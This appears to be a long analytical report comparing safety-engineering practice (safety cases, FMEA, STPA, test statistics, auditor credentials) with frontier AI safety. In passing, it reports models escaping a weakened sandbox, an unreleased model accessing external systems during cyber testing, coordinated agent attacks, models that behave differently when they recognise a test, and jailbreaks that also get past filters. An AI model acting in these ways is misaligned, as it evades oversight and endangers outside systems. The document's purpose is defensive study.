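1. Describe the whole system, including the people and software around the models, and where it will operate.
2. Name the outcomes it must not cause, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
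3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who can retrain the model will obey the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as one agent and the classifier that monitors it.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The attack on Hugging Face illustrates why the sixth step matters. The agents communicated through a message board, so a developer could have examined each agent separately, found it acceptable and still missed the danger.

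Clymer and colleagues also describe four arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. Suppose the worry is that a model will help someone attack a power company's computers. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't give enough help even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to, but claims that safeguards would stop the attack. A developer making a trustworthiness argument claims that the model would reliably refuse, and one making a deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

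To support an inability argument, testers first list ways to carry out the attack. They then design simpler tasks that any model able to help with the attack could also do, and train the model to do them. If it still fails, it probably can't help with the attack. This conclusion is justified only if the training brought out everything the model can do and the testers were about as inventive as real attackers. Testers also have to allow for software that people may later build around the model to make it more capable.

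Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability case for an imaginary trillion-parameter model. The developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. The evidence includes capability evaluations, expert opinion and a report from outside red-teamers. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and expect early cases to use vaguer objectives. The evidence in their sketch can't establish that the objective is met, because nobody can derive a figure like one in ten million from expert opinion and a set of evaluations.

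Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, known as inability arguments, were expected to stop working as models improved. This has already happened in cybersecurity at OpenAI, which rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. The company now has to argue from its safeguards or from the model's behaviour, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting either kind of argument.

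McDermid and colleagues warn that deferring to an AI adviser is risky because the adviser could share the weaknesses of the model it is judging, especially if both learned from the same data. They also compare the task to the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever stop, and which no program can solve. That comparison is too strong, because the adviser has to judge only one model, and only well enough to be useful. Shared weaknesses are a more serious danger, and one familiar to engineers who have calculated common-cause failures.

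### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine this frontier research from the point of view of safety engineering. They belong to York's doctoral centre for safe AI, and Habli also co-wrote the comparison of upstream and downstream safety. Members of one profession would routinely review each other's work like this. They call the research valuable but find that it departs from the methods that frontier researchers claim to borrow.

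They think it contains too little hazard analysis. Safety engineers normally list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risks and record what remains. The safety case then draws on that record. Frontier cases tend to start instead with a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues ask how such a case would treat a badly specified goal, which can cause small harms as well as large ones. Clymer and colleagues give thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage as examples of a catastrophe, and it is unclear whether a badly specified goal that did less harm would count as a hazard.

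Clymer and colleagues partly meet this objection by asking developers to name unacceptable outcomes, which is a kind of hazard identification. Feakins and colleagues accept that a "threat model" is close to what they call a hazardous event. Clymer and colleagues also chose to write only about catastrophes. A developer can reasonably limit a safety case to some harms if it states the limit clearly, but it cannot then use the case to claim that the model is safe in general.

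Another objection is that frontier safety cases concentrate on release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want an AI model's safety case to cover the choice of training data, the model's design and its eventual retirement. They suspect that the focus on release has already misled other researchers, some of whom wrote in 2025 that testing can stop once a developer has a compelling safety case.

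Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document. They want developers to sketch it during design and update it after release. If a case relies on a model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share and revise the case when somebody finds a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues likewise want auditors to keep checking a case and withdraw approval if it no longer holds. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the passage by Buhl and colleagues but consider it too brief.

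A 2026 incident supports their emphasis on the whole life of the system. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A safety case for the release alone would have come too late to cover that testing.

In *Safety Cases*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers keep their safety commitments to governments. They also set out open questions about method. Feakins and colleagues say the paper does discuss steps during development, but divides the work into separate cases, including one for the first stage of training. They fear that this would hide how decisions at one stage affect another. But dividing the work is not wrong in itself. McDermid and colleagues propose a safety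 case with separate modules for the general model, the version trained for a particular purpose and the complete system. With either approach, somebody has to check the connections between the parts.

The last group of objections concerns notation and sources. In one published template, evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber-attack, with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues are right that this breaks the rules of a notation based on claims, arguments and evidence. But the fault is small, because GSN allows evidence to support a goal directly, and their own GSN diagram does the same. It matters more that a reader can tell why the evidence is sufficient.

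They also criticise the proposal by Clymer and colleagues that a second team should write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Yet McDermid and colleagues thought that hearing both sides might have considerable merit for advanced AI. Since Habli co-wrote both papers, the proposal looks like a question safety engineers have not settled rather than a beginner's mistake by AI researchers.

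The individual complaints reflect a broader dispute over whether frontier AI developers can rely on other industries' record with safety cases. Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommend safety cases partly because other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record counts for little if safety cases for frontier AI leave out the methods those industries used. The reply is sound, but the record is also weaker than it looks. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Their paper also cites critics who warn of false assurance, including Nancy Leveson and Alan Wassyng, who both worked on checking the shutdown software at Darlington.

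### Does writing the case bias the writer?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a different objection. A LessWrong post, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, quotes his concern about "putting researchers in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". Someone asked to prove a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have only a small effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. He would prefer companies to publish reports on the risks.

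Feakins and colleagues see this as a version of their own complaint, because they also warn against documents that merely confirm what a company already believes. But better hazard analysis would not fully address Greenblatt's complaint, because a team can follow every step correctly and still choose the more comfortable reading of an ambiguous result.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years, and they had treated the work largely as paperwork. The contractors had plenty of experience in aviation, so experience alone does not stop engineers from assuming that a system is safe.

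Greenblatt's proposal does not remove the bias either, since a company reporting on its own risks also has reasons to play them down. An independent reviewer with access to the raw results would help with both kinds of document. The LessWrong post also mentions a more modest use for safety cases, as a common document for researchers, engineers and policymakers to discuss. They can disagree about a particular claim without having trained in the same field.

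### Two hazard analyses for machine learning

Kroll and colleagues argue that benchmarks and red teaming mostly test a component, whereas accidents often come from the way components, people and organisations interact. An accident can happen even when every part works as intended. But they go too far in rejecting talk of risk from AI itself. When Anthropic put several models in the same weakened sandbox, some escaped far more often than others, so the model matters too. Their main point is still a good reason to want methods that examine more than the model.

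In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot could give the adult dose of a medicine for a child. The team might score this 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. The chatbot might also refuse harmless questions, which could score 2, 9 and 8, again giving 144. A sensible pharmacist would treat the wrong dose as more urgent, so the team cannot rely on the total alone.

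STPA starts with the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They then ask when each command, or its absence, could be unsafe, and what could cause that.

In an STPA of a cyber evaluation at a frontier laboratory, one loss would be damage to an outside company, and one command would be the order to stop the test. It would be unsafe for staff to fail to give the order, give it too late, or stop only some of the agents. A possible cause is that the monitoring software shows each agent separately, so nobody sees that hundreds of them are working together. The team could add a display of traffic between agents before the test begins. They can find this problem without estimating how likely any model is to misbehave.

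In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people in the technology industry about their views on FMEA and STPA. The interviews took place between June and August 2022. The participants came from six companies, and all worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each method, discussing how they would apply it to a system they had assessed before.

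Most participants liked the structure. They described their existing methods as inconsistent, and one researcher thought that listing failures, causes and remedies would be useful because nobody had formalised this well for machine learning. They also preferred to do the analysis early, while a team could still change the design. Several noticed that FMEA leaves out how people interact with a system. STPA covers those interactions, but participants found it less familiar and wanted evidence that it works before investing in it.

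Large models caused particular difficulty. An FMEA team can list a tyre's functions, but one researcher pointed out that a large model's functions are spread through it without clear boundaries. Participants also doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined use. Another researcher said they often could not tell whether a harm was 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely, which makes frequency hard to score.

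The companies' incentives were another obstacle. Product teams wanted to launch, and participants often had no power to make them fix problems. One product manager thought companies would need to "hire an entirely new type of person". If so, publishing a good guide to these methods would not be enough to spread them to AI companies.

None of the study's participants carried out an FMEA or an STPA, and none had expertise in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues describe the answers as first impressions. The study therefore shows that the methods appealed to potential users, but not that the methods would find hazards that existing ones miss. In an earlier study with eight practitioners, Nikolas Martelaro and his co-authors concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

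In "Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA" (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for controlling an untrusted model. He listed unsafe control actions, traced possible causes for some of them and concluded that STPA could reveal causes that a less systematic analysis might miss. The system existed only on paper, so his results cannot show whether those causes would matter in practice.

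### How much can testing prove?

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and testers try *n* requests without seeing a failure. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show that the model fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 requests, testers therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

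A laboratory can easily run 3,000 automated tests, but stricter limits soon require an impossible amount of testing. By the same rule, a carmaker would need three billion hours of driving to support a limit of one collision in a billion hours. Buhl and colleagues' limit of one catastrophe per ten million years would take 30 million years to demonstrate this way. In "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained how little a good record proves. Someone who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it about an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

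Plant engineers get around this limit by testing the pressure vessel's relief valve and its trip separately. They have reason to think the two will rarely fail together, so they can multiply two modest failure rates to get a very low one.

An AI developer can try the same calculation. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 100 harmful requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, 1 harmful request in 10,000 gets through. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter. If the filter misses half of the harmful requests the model complies with, 1 in 200 gets through, which is 50 times as many.

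McDermid and colleagues compare the targets in safety engineering, which can be one dangerous failure in a million operations or fewer, with jailbreak tests in which tens of per cent of attempts succeed. They point out that the importance of this gap depends on the context. A success rate that is a nuisance when jailbreaks make a homework helper swear would be intolerable in a model that could open valves at a chemical plant.

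### When users attack and models change

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use. This is reasonable for the pressure trip, because gas does not build up faster when a valve has seized. But attackers look for requests that a model handles badly. A model might pass 3,000 random tests and then fail nearly every time for people who know a particular trick. Once one of them posts it online, the failure rate in the tests is weak evidence of the failure rate in use.

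Clymer and colleagues point out that users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. They also describe "black swans", rare inputs that cause disastrous behaviour. Suppose one request in a million has this effect. A developer who tests 10,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. A released model that handles 10 million requests a day will receive about ten of them daily, even if nobody attacks it.

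Tests also have to be independent of each other. Testers might write 30 harmful requests and reword each one 100 times to get 3,000 tests. If the model always treats different wordings of a request alike, these provide only as much evidence as 30 tests, and the true failure rate could be nearly 10 per cent. The problem is worse if the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, because more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

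Changes to the model also weaken the evidence. Three thousand successful tests of one version don't prove anything definite about the next. A developer can easily repeat the automated tests, but not weeks of work by outside experts. Lee and colleagues add that many companies build products on models from another supplier that may update them without notice. A hospital could approve a system in March and unknowingly use a different one in April. The hospital can require the supplier by contract to keep the old version available, and can run its own tests before switching.

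For some tasks there is also no agreed right answer to test against. Lee and colleagues include a case study of an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Testers can compare its scores with those of experienced officials, but officials disagree and make mistakes. Finding that the system is "no worse than" the existing process is useful only if somebody knows how good that process was.

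### What survives the move

Methods for organising knowledge carry over better than methods for calculating a failure rate.

| Method | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Almost intact | Entries for misuse and for behaviour that appears only after training |
| Independent review | Almost intact | Access to models and raw test results |
| Safety case | With new content | Arguments about safeguards and the model's behaviour, and frequent updates |
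| STPA | With new content | Models, users and monitoring software as controllers |
| FMEA | In part | Useful for the software and procedures around a model, but doubtful for the model's internal parts |
| Safety integrity levels | In name only, so far | A measurable failure rate for each safeguard |
| Failure rates from testing | Only for stable models and ordinary use | Separate evidence about attackers and new versions |
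| Proof that the software is correct | Not for a whole frontier model | Still possible for some of the software around it |

A hazard log lists hazards, the action taken on each and the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers already have much of the material for one in their evaluations and system cards. A log would make it harder to forget a problem between one model and the next.

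They also see a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels in the laboratories' capability thresholds. The resemblance is limited, because SIL 2 limits how often a trip may fail, while a Critical rating describes how much damage a model could do. A true counterpart would set a failure rate for the safeguards on a Critical model, such as one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts by skilled attackers. Nobody can yet verify such a figure with much confidence, because future attackers may be more skilled than past ones.

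Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks. The analysts at Darlington could compare the shutdown code with a complete table of what it should do, but no such table exists for a chatbot. A developer can still write precise rules for which files an agent may open or which computers it may contact, and ordinary software can enforce them. Engineers could check that software much as the analysts checked the shutdown code.

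An engineer from a chemical plant could therefore soon be useful at a frontier laboratory, by running a hazard analysis of a planned test or finding an unsupported claim in a safety case. She would still need a machine-learning colleague to tell her whether the test had brought out the model's full abilities. That colleague could probably learn to read a safety case in a few days, but would need much longer to learn which questions an experienced assessor asks.

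## Which credentials does each setting require?

An employer who cannot tell whether an assessor asks good questions may look for a credential instead. There are several kinds. Some work is illegal without a licence. In Britain, only fitters on an official register may repair a gas boiler. A regulator can also authorise people outside government to do some of its checking, as when British garages test cars for roadworthiness. Other certificates have no legal force, but employers or assessors expect them, much as parents might want a babysitter who has done a first-aid course. Anyone can also pay for a course and get a certificate that no employer or regulator has asked for.

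The table applies these distinctions to engineers in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

| Setting | Licence required by law | Authority delegated by a regulator | Certificate that employers or assessors expect | Voluntary course certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | None | None | None | Privacy, online safety, AI |
| Process plants | None for functional safety; a general engineering licence for some work | To inspection bodies, for some pressure equipment | Often a TÜV or CFSE functional safety certificate | HAZOP, IEC 61511 |
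| Cars | None | To testing organisations in Europe | Sometimes an ISO 26262 certificate | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Aircraft | None for most design work | To individual engineers and to companies | None in general | DO-178C |
| Medical devices | None, though EU law sets qualifications for one compliance post | To assessment organisations in the EU | None in general | ISO 14971, IEC 62304 |
| Frontier models | None | None | None | AIGP, CertifAIEd, TAISE |

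The general engineering licence in the second row is mainly American. Each state licenses professional engineers, who take personal responsibility for engineering services they offer to the public. Most states exempt many engineers who work for an industrial company on its own products or plant. A consultant may therefore need a licence to design a pressure trip that an employee of the plant's owner could design without one.

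### Competence and independence in the standards

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 make the organisation responsible for using competent people and for keeping records of their competence, but neither standard names a certificate that is sufficient proof of competence. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also requires the organisation to have a procedure for managing competence and to reassess its staff periodically. When deciding whether someone is competent for a job, the organisation should consider how serious a failure would be, which safety integrity level (SIL) applies, how new the design is and what the person has done before. An engineer who has specified twenty pressure trips may be competent to specify another, but not one that uses a neural network.

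ISO 26262 also leaves it to the company to judge competence, but it is more specific about independence. For a function graded ASIL C, the functional safety assessor must be on a different team from the developers and have a different direct manager. For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority to release the product. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had one hazard that might rate ASIL C. At that rating, its assessor could still work for the same carmaker as the developers.

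The review of the hazard analysis needs the highest degree of independence whatever the grade. This makes sense because the analysis determines the grade. If the grade decided how independent this review had to be, a team that rated its hazards too low would escape the scrutiny that could expose the mistake.

A company has to check independence and competence separately, because a payroll employee would be independent of SMIRK's developers but could not assess a braking system.

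### What a functional safety certificate proves

Certificates are popular because companies can put them in their competence records. Several separate German inspection bodies have "TÜV" in their names and run different schemes, so "TÜV certified" can mean more than one thing.

One of the best-known certificates is TÜV Rheinland's Functional Safety Engineer. Candidates need at least three years' experience in functional safety, and either a degree or an employer's confirmation that they work at an engineer's level. They usually take a three-day course in a particular field, such as process plants or machinery, and sit an exam of up to four hours the next day. The exam has multiple-choice and open questions, and the pass mark is 75 per cent.

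An engineer can learn to calculate the reliability of a pressure trip in three days, but not how valves fail in practice. The experience requirement is supposed to cover this, but it is a weak check because an engineer could spend three years copying the same calculation from one project to the next.

The Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) scheme has two grades, the lower of which is Certified Functional Safety Professional. The expert grade requires much more experience and a harder exam, which tests problem-solving as well as recall of the standards. Candidates specialise, for example in process plants, machinery, or hardware and software development. The scheme therefore treats knowledge of the standards as shared and much of the other expertise as specific to one kind of work.

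Car engineers can take similar certificates in ISO 26262. Employers give functional safety certificates varying weight. Saphira AI expects one from candidates for its industrial post, whereas Woven by Toyota lists one only as nice to have. The TÜV and CFSE schemes both began before companies used much machine learning in their products, and they concentrate on conventional hardware and software. A certificate holder may know how to divide a failure target between a sensor and a valve but not how to check whether a set of training images includes enough children.

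### Signing on behalf of a regulator

Suppose a company wants approval for a camera that helps pilots find the runway. Its engineers run the tests and write the reports. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can let a designated engineering representative examine this evidence. Representatives are experienced engineers whom the FAA appoints for a particular technical field, such as structures or electronic systems. Some work for a manufacturer and others are consultants. If the evidence shows that the design complies with the rules, the representative can approve it on the FAA's behalf, within the limits of the appointment. The FAA still decides whether to certify the aircraft.

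When choosing representatives, the FAA considers their education, their experience and how well they have worked with the agency. It supervises them, decides which questions to delegate and can end an appointment. Without a recognised standard for learned models, the FAA would probably want to judge a neural network itself rather than delegate the decision.

The FAA also delegates approval to whole companies, whose own staff examine the evidence. Boeing had this authority when it developed the 737 MAX. After the aircraft's fatal accidents, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and penalises managers who interfere with them. In Europe, EASA approves a company as a design organisation, and the company nominates verification engineers to check and sign documents that others have written.

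Of the credentials in the table, the FAA's appointments come closest to a regulator choosing individual safety engineers, but they are narrower than a licence. An engineer whom the FAA appointed to approve one manufacturer's data cannot use that appointment at a rival, whereas a surgeon keeps her licence when she moves to another hospital in the same state.

European Union law requires most medical device manufacturers to employ a person responsible for regulatory compliance. That person needs a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus a year of experience in regulation or quality management for medical devices. Four years of such experience can replace the degree. A lawyer could therefore hold the post at a company that makes stroke-detection software, but the law requires no qualification for the engineer who decides whether the model misses too many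 strokes.

### Games and frontier models

The law requires no personal credential in either setting. For games with player chat, Ofcom's codes under Britain's Online Safety Act recommend that a named senior person be accountable for compliance. Neither that person nor the engineer who sets the threshold on a grooming filter has to pass an exam.

Frontier laboratories can also let someone run the tests behind a Critical rating, or build the filter that protects the public from the model, without any credential. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but those duties belong to the companies. Specialists who work with classified information on weapons may need a security clearance, which certifies that a government trusts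 them with secrets, not that they design good tests.

### What the newer AI certificates test

Several associations have started to sell AI certificates. Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, which has the title closest to "AI safety engineer", describes a ten-module course that the alliance developed with Northeastern University. The modules cover ethics, governance, privacy, cloud security and how generative AI works, among other subjects. No module title mentions hazard analysis, safety cases or functional safety.

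The exam has 60 multiple-choice questions, six for each module, and candidates need 48 correct answers (80 per cent) to pass. If the pass mark applies only to the total, a candidate could pass with every question wrong in two modules, such as "Introduction to AI Security and Safety" and "AI Model Lifecycle and Threat Taxonomy". Candidates need no experience or earlier qualification. The $795 price includes the course and two attempts at the exam.

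CertifAIEd, an AI ethics certificate from the engineering association IEEE, covers accountability, transparency, privacy, algorithmic bias and IEEE's own method for assessing them. Applicants need a year's experience of using AI at work, which is much less demanding than a year of building AI systems or making them safe. They take a course and pass an exam, and the certificate lasts three years. Non-members pay $1,448 for the self-study course, exam and certificate. IEEE recommends the certificate to human resources staff, insurance underwriters and lawyers as well as AI developers. The certificate's public register lists fewer than 200 people.

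The AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) comes from the IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals. Its exam covers the basics of AI, the relevant laws and standards, and how an organisation should govern the AI it develops or uses. Candidates do not need work experience. The IAPP calls its certifications "standalone credentials" and warns that the exam questions do not correspond directly to its training materials, which makes it harder to pass just by memorising the course.

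IAPP also has accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board under ISO 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people. This accreditation covers how an organisation sets exams and awards certificates. It does not mean that a regulator accepts a certificate holder's opinion on whether an AI system is safe. No AI regulator appears to require the AIGP, CertifAIEd or TAISE, or to treat any of them as sufficient proof of competence.

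Employers may still value certificates. In Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026), recruiters describe looking for consultants to assess a technology company's uses of AI. The client wanted lawyers who knew something about technology, compliance or data protection, and the recruiters found only a handful of people who already did exactly this work. The AIGP counted in a candidate's favour, but the client still trained its new consultants thoroughly before they started.

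Another group of certificates builds on existing occupations. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* reports that ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, offers separate AI certificates in audit, security management and risk, and plans one in governance for early 2027. Candidates for the risk certificate must already hold one of 25 other certifications, according to SecurityBrief US. ISACA is in effect treating AI as a specialism within existing occupations. Abbott would call this established groups extending their jurisdiction to a new kind of work.

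### The occupation that IAPP describes

Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which IAPP published on 30 September 2026, is the association's attempt to define the AI governance professional. IAPP drew on four years of its own surveys and on job advertisements from January to July 2026, then sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. The framework has one part for executives who oversee AI and another for the professionals who support them.

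Casovan found that AI governance "is not just one thing" and that organisations spread it across many roles. The framework therefore describes a division of labour more than a single job. A lawyer might decide which rules apply to a hospital's stroke software, a product manager might restrict its use to scans that a doctor will read promptly, and an assurance specialist might check that the hospital complies.

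IAPP collected only advertisements that explicitly called for AI governance work, which also limited the occupation its framework could describe. Woven by Toyota's functional safety post might have qualified because it includes helping with AI governance guidelines. An advertisement for an engineer to work out what happens when a robot's camera fails would not have qualified unless it also mentioned governance. The framework's eight types include technical and assurance work, so some AI safety engineers could fit, but it defines the wider group of people who decide how an organisation should use AI.

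That group is closely connected to privacy. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research in which 67 per cent of companies made their privacy teams mainly responsible for AI governance. Casovan admits that surveying privacy professionals introduces some bias. Whatever the true figure is, few privacy teams could calculate, or would need to calculate, the failure rate of a pressure trip.

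### New laws for auditors

An engineer tries to make a system safe, while an auditor checks a developer's claims and procedures. Suppose a laboratory promises to test a model's safeguards against jailbreaks before release. Engineers build the safeguards and run the tests. An auditor asks to see the results, confirms that the tests took place before the release, and finds out who decided that the results were good enough. They need some of the same knowledge, but new American laws focus on the auditor.

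CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the text of a California law that became final on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the law must first register with the state. The law covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An "AI auditor" is a person or firm that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party, so the requirement applies to outside auditors rather than the engineers who develop the system.

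Auditors must register, but the law sets no exam and no minimum experience. An auditor must provide its contact details, describe its services and methods, and list the laws it audits against. It must also list any relevant certifications, but it does not need to have any. An auditor with the AIGP could list that certification, and the state would publish it alongside a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

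Once registered, an auditor must ensure that its team has the knowledge and skills for each audit. The state agency may later adopt further standards of competence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond.

The rules on independence are more detailed than those on competence. Auditors may not check their own work or have an interest that could impair their judgement. A firm may not assign anyone who, within the previous twelve months, worked for the developer and had an important role in the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking such a job for twelve months afterwards, but the final text dropped this. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer can therefore apply the day after the audit,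 and might be reluctant to make a bad impression during it.

If licensed accountants follow their own profession's standards, California law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence and on the contents of the report. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. An accountancy licence is therefore the only personal licence that makes it easier for an AI auditor to comply with the law in California. There is a case for this, because accountants have long experience of checking companies that pay them, and their code forbids them to take on work they are not competent to do. But an accountant would still need help to judge whether a red team had tried hard enough.

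Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York have no equivalent requirement for frontier developers. A first violation of the Illinois act can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

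In May, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) required an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The lead auditor had to sign the report. The enacted version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, differs from the amendment in places, so the final requirements may not be identical.

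The amendment applied its competence requirement to the firm as a whole. A consultancy could qualify by hiring two former evaluation engineers on contract, and neither they nor the lead auditor would need a certificate. The auditor also only had to determine whether the developer had complied with the law's requirements, such as writing a safety framework and following it. A developer with a vague framework might therefore pass more easily than one that had made specific commitments.

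Auditors also lack an agreed standard. *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies* reports that critics objected to compulsory audits when no nationally recognised AI auditing standards existed. California's law allows for this by requiring auditors to use widely recognised industry standards only where appropriate ones are available. Two auditors could therefore examine the same laboratory competently and disagree about whether its monitoring was adequate.

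More audits are likely. A second California measure, SB 813, sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law (CIO Dive). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Who is qualified to audit a frontier laboratory?

The supply of auditors may not keep up with demand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Because a single organisation may not have all of this, they suggest that auditors subcontract some of the work or form consortia. They see increasing the number of audit providers quickly, without lowering their quality, as one of the most urgent challenges.

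An audit of something like OpenAI's July 2026 cyber evaluation would show the difficulty. One person would have to judge whether the tests brought out the models' full abilities, and another whether the network really isolated the agents. Somebody would also have to establish who had the authority to stop the test. The people who know most about these questions often work for the laboratories. If they become auditors, they may have to assess former colleagues, and a strict independence rule would exclude them for a time. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between laboratories and auditors in either direction, which would improve independence but at first worsen the shortage of qualified auditors.

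One proposal would create an accreditation programme with several levels of certification and endorsements for particular specialities. It would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. California's registry can also remove auditors, but it does not examine their competence before admitting them.

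The audits proposed in the paper are broader than those in the Illinois amendment. Auditors would compare a laboratory's practices with the best in the industry as well as with its own promises and the law. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, but they are also well placed to know how few people can do it.

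### What each credential leaves out

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a way to compare the credentials. He is an independent researcher, and the framework is his own proposal rather than an agreed standard. He divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

- **Domain knowledge:** how the system works and how a failure in one part spreads to others.
- **Standards expertise:** which standards apply and how to get approval.
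- **Operational experience:** how systems fail in use, as opposed to how theory predicts they will.
- **Contextual understanding:** why the same fault is more serious in one place than another.
- **Judgement:** a sense of how likely and how severe a harm is, developed by comparing past predictions with what happened.

A person can be strong in one dimension and weak in another. Siddique gives the example of a compliance specialist who has memorised ISO 26262 but does not understand a car's control systems well enough to recognise a new kind of failure. The table gives a rough assessment of what each credential certifies in each dimension.

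| Credential | Domain knowledge | Standards | Operational experience | Context | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland engineer | In part | Yes | Three years, with little check on their quality | Little | Little |
| CFSE | Yes, in one specialism | Yes | A longer record | In part | In part |
| FAA engineering representative | Yes, in one technical field | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, through the FAA's view of past work |
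| AIGP | AI governance | AI laws and frameworks | No | Little | Little |
| CertifAIEd | AI ethics | IEEE's method | One year of using AI | Little | Little |
| TAISE | Basics of AI and cloud security | AI and security frameworks | No | Little | Little |
| California auditor registration | No | Disclosed but not tested | No | No | No |

Most of these credentials are strongest on standards, probably because standards are the easiest subject to examine. Questions about context often have no single right answer, unlike a question about what a standard requires at SIL 2. Siddique rates an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot as low severity in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. He also expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system, which would make it hard to write a marking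 scheme.

The five dimensions have had little testing of their own. Siddique accepts that they tend to occur together in practice. Operational experience and judgement are especially hard to separate, since both come from seeing how earlier systems turned out. His paper is mainly about how AI assistants affect safety analysis, and he does not measure whether engineers who score well on the five dimensions produce safer products.

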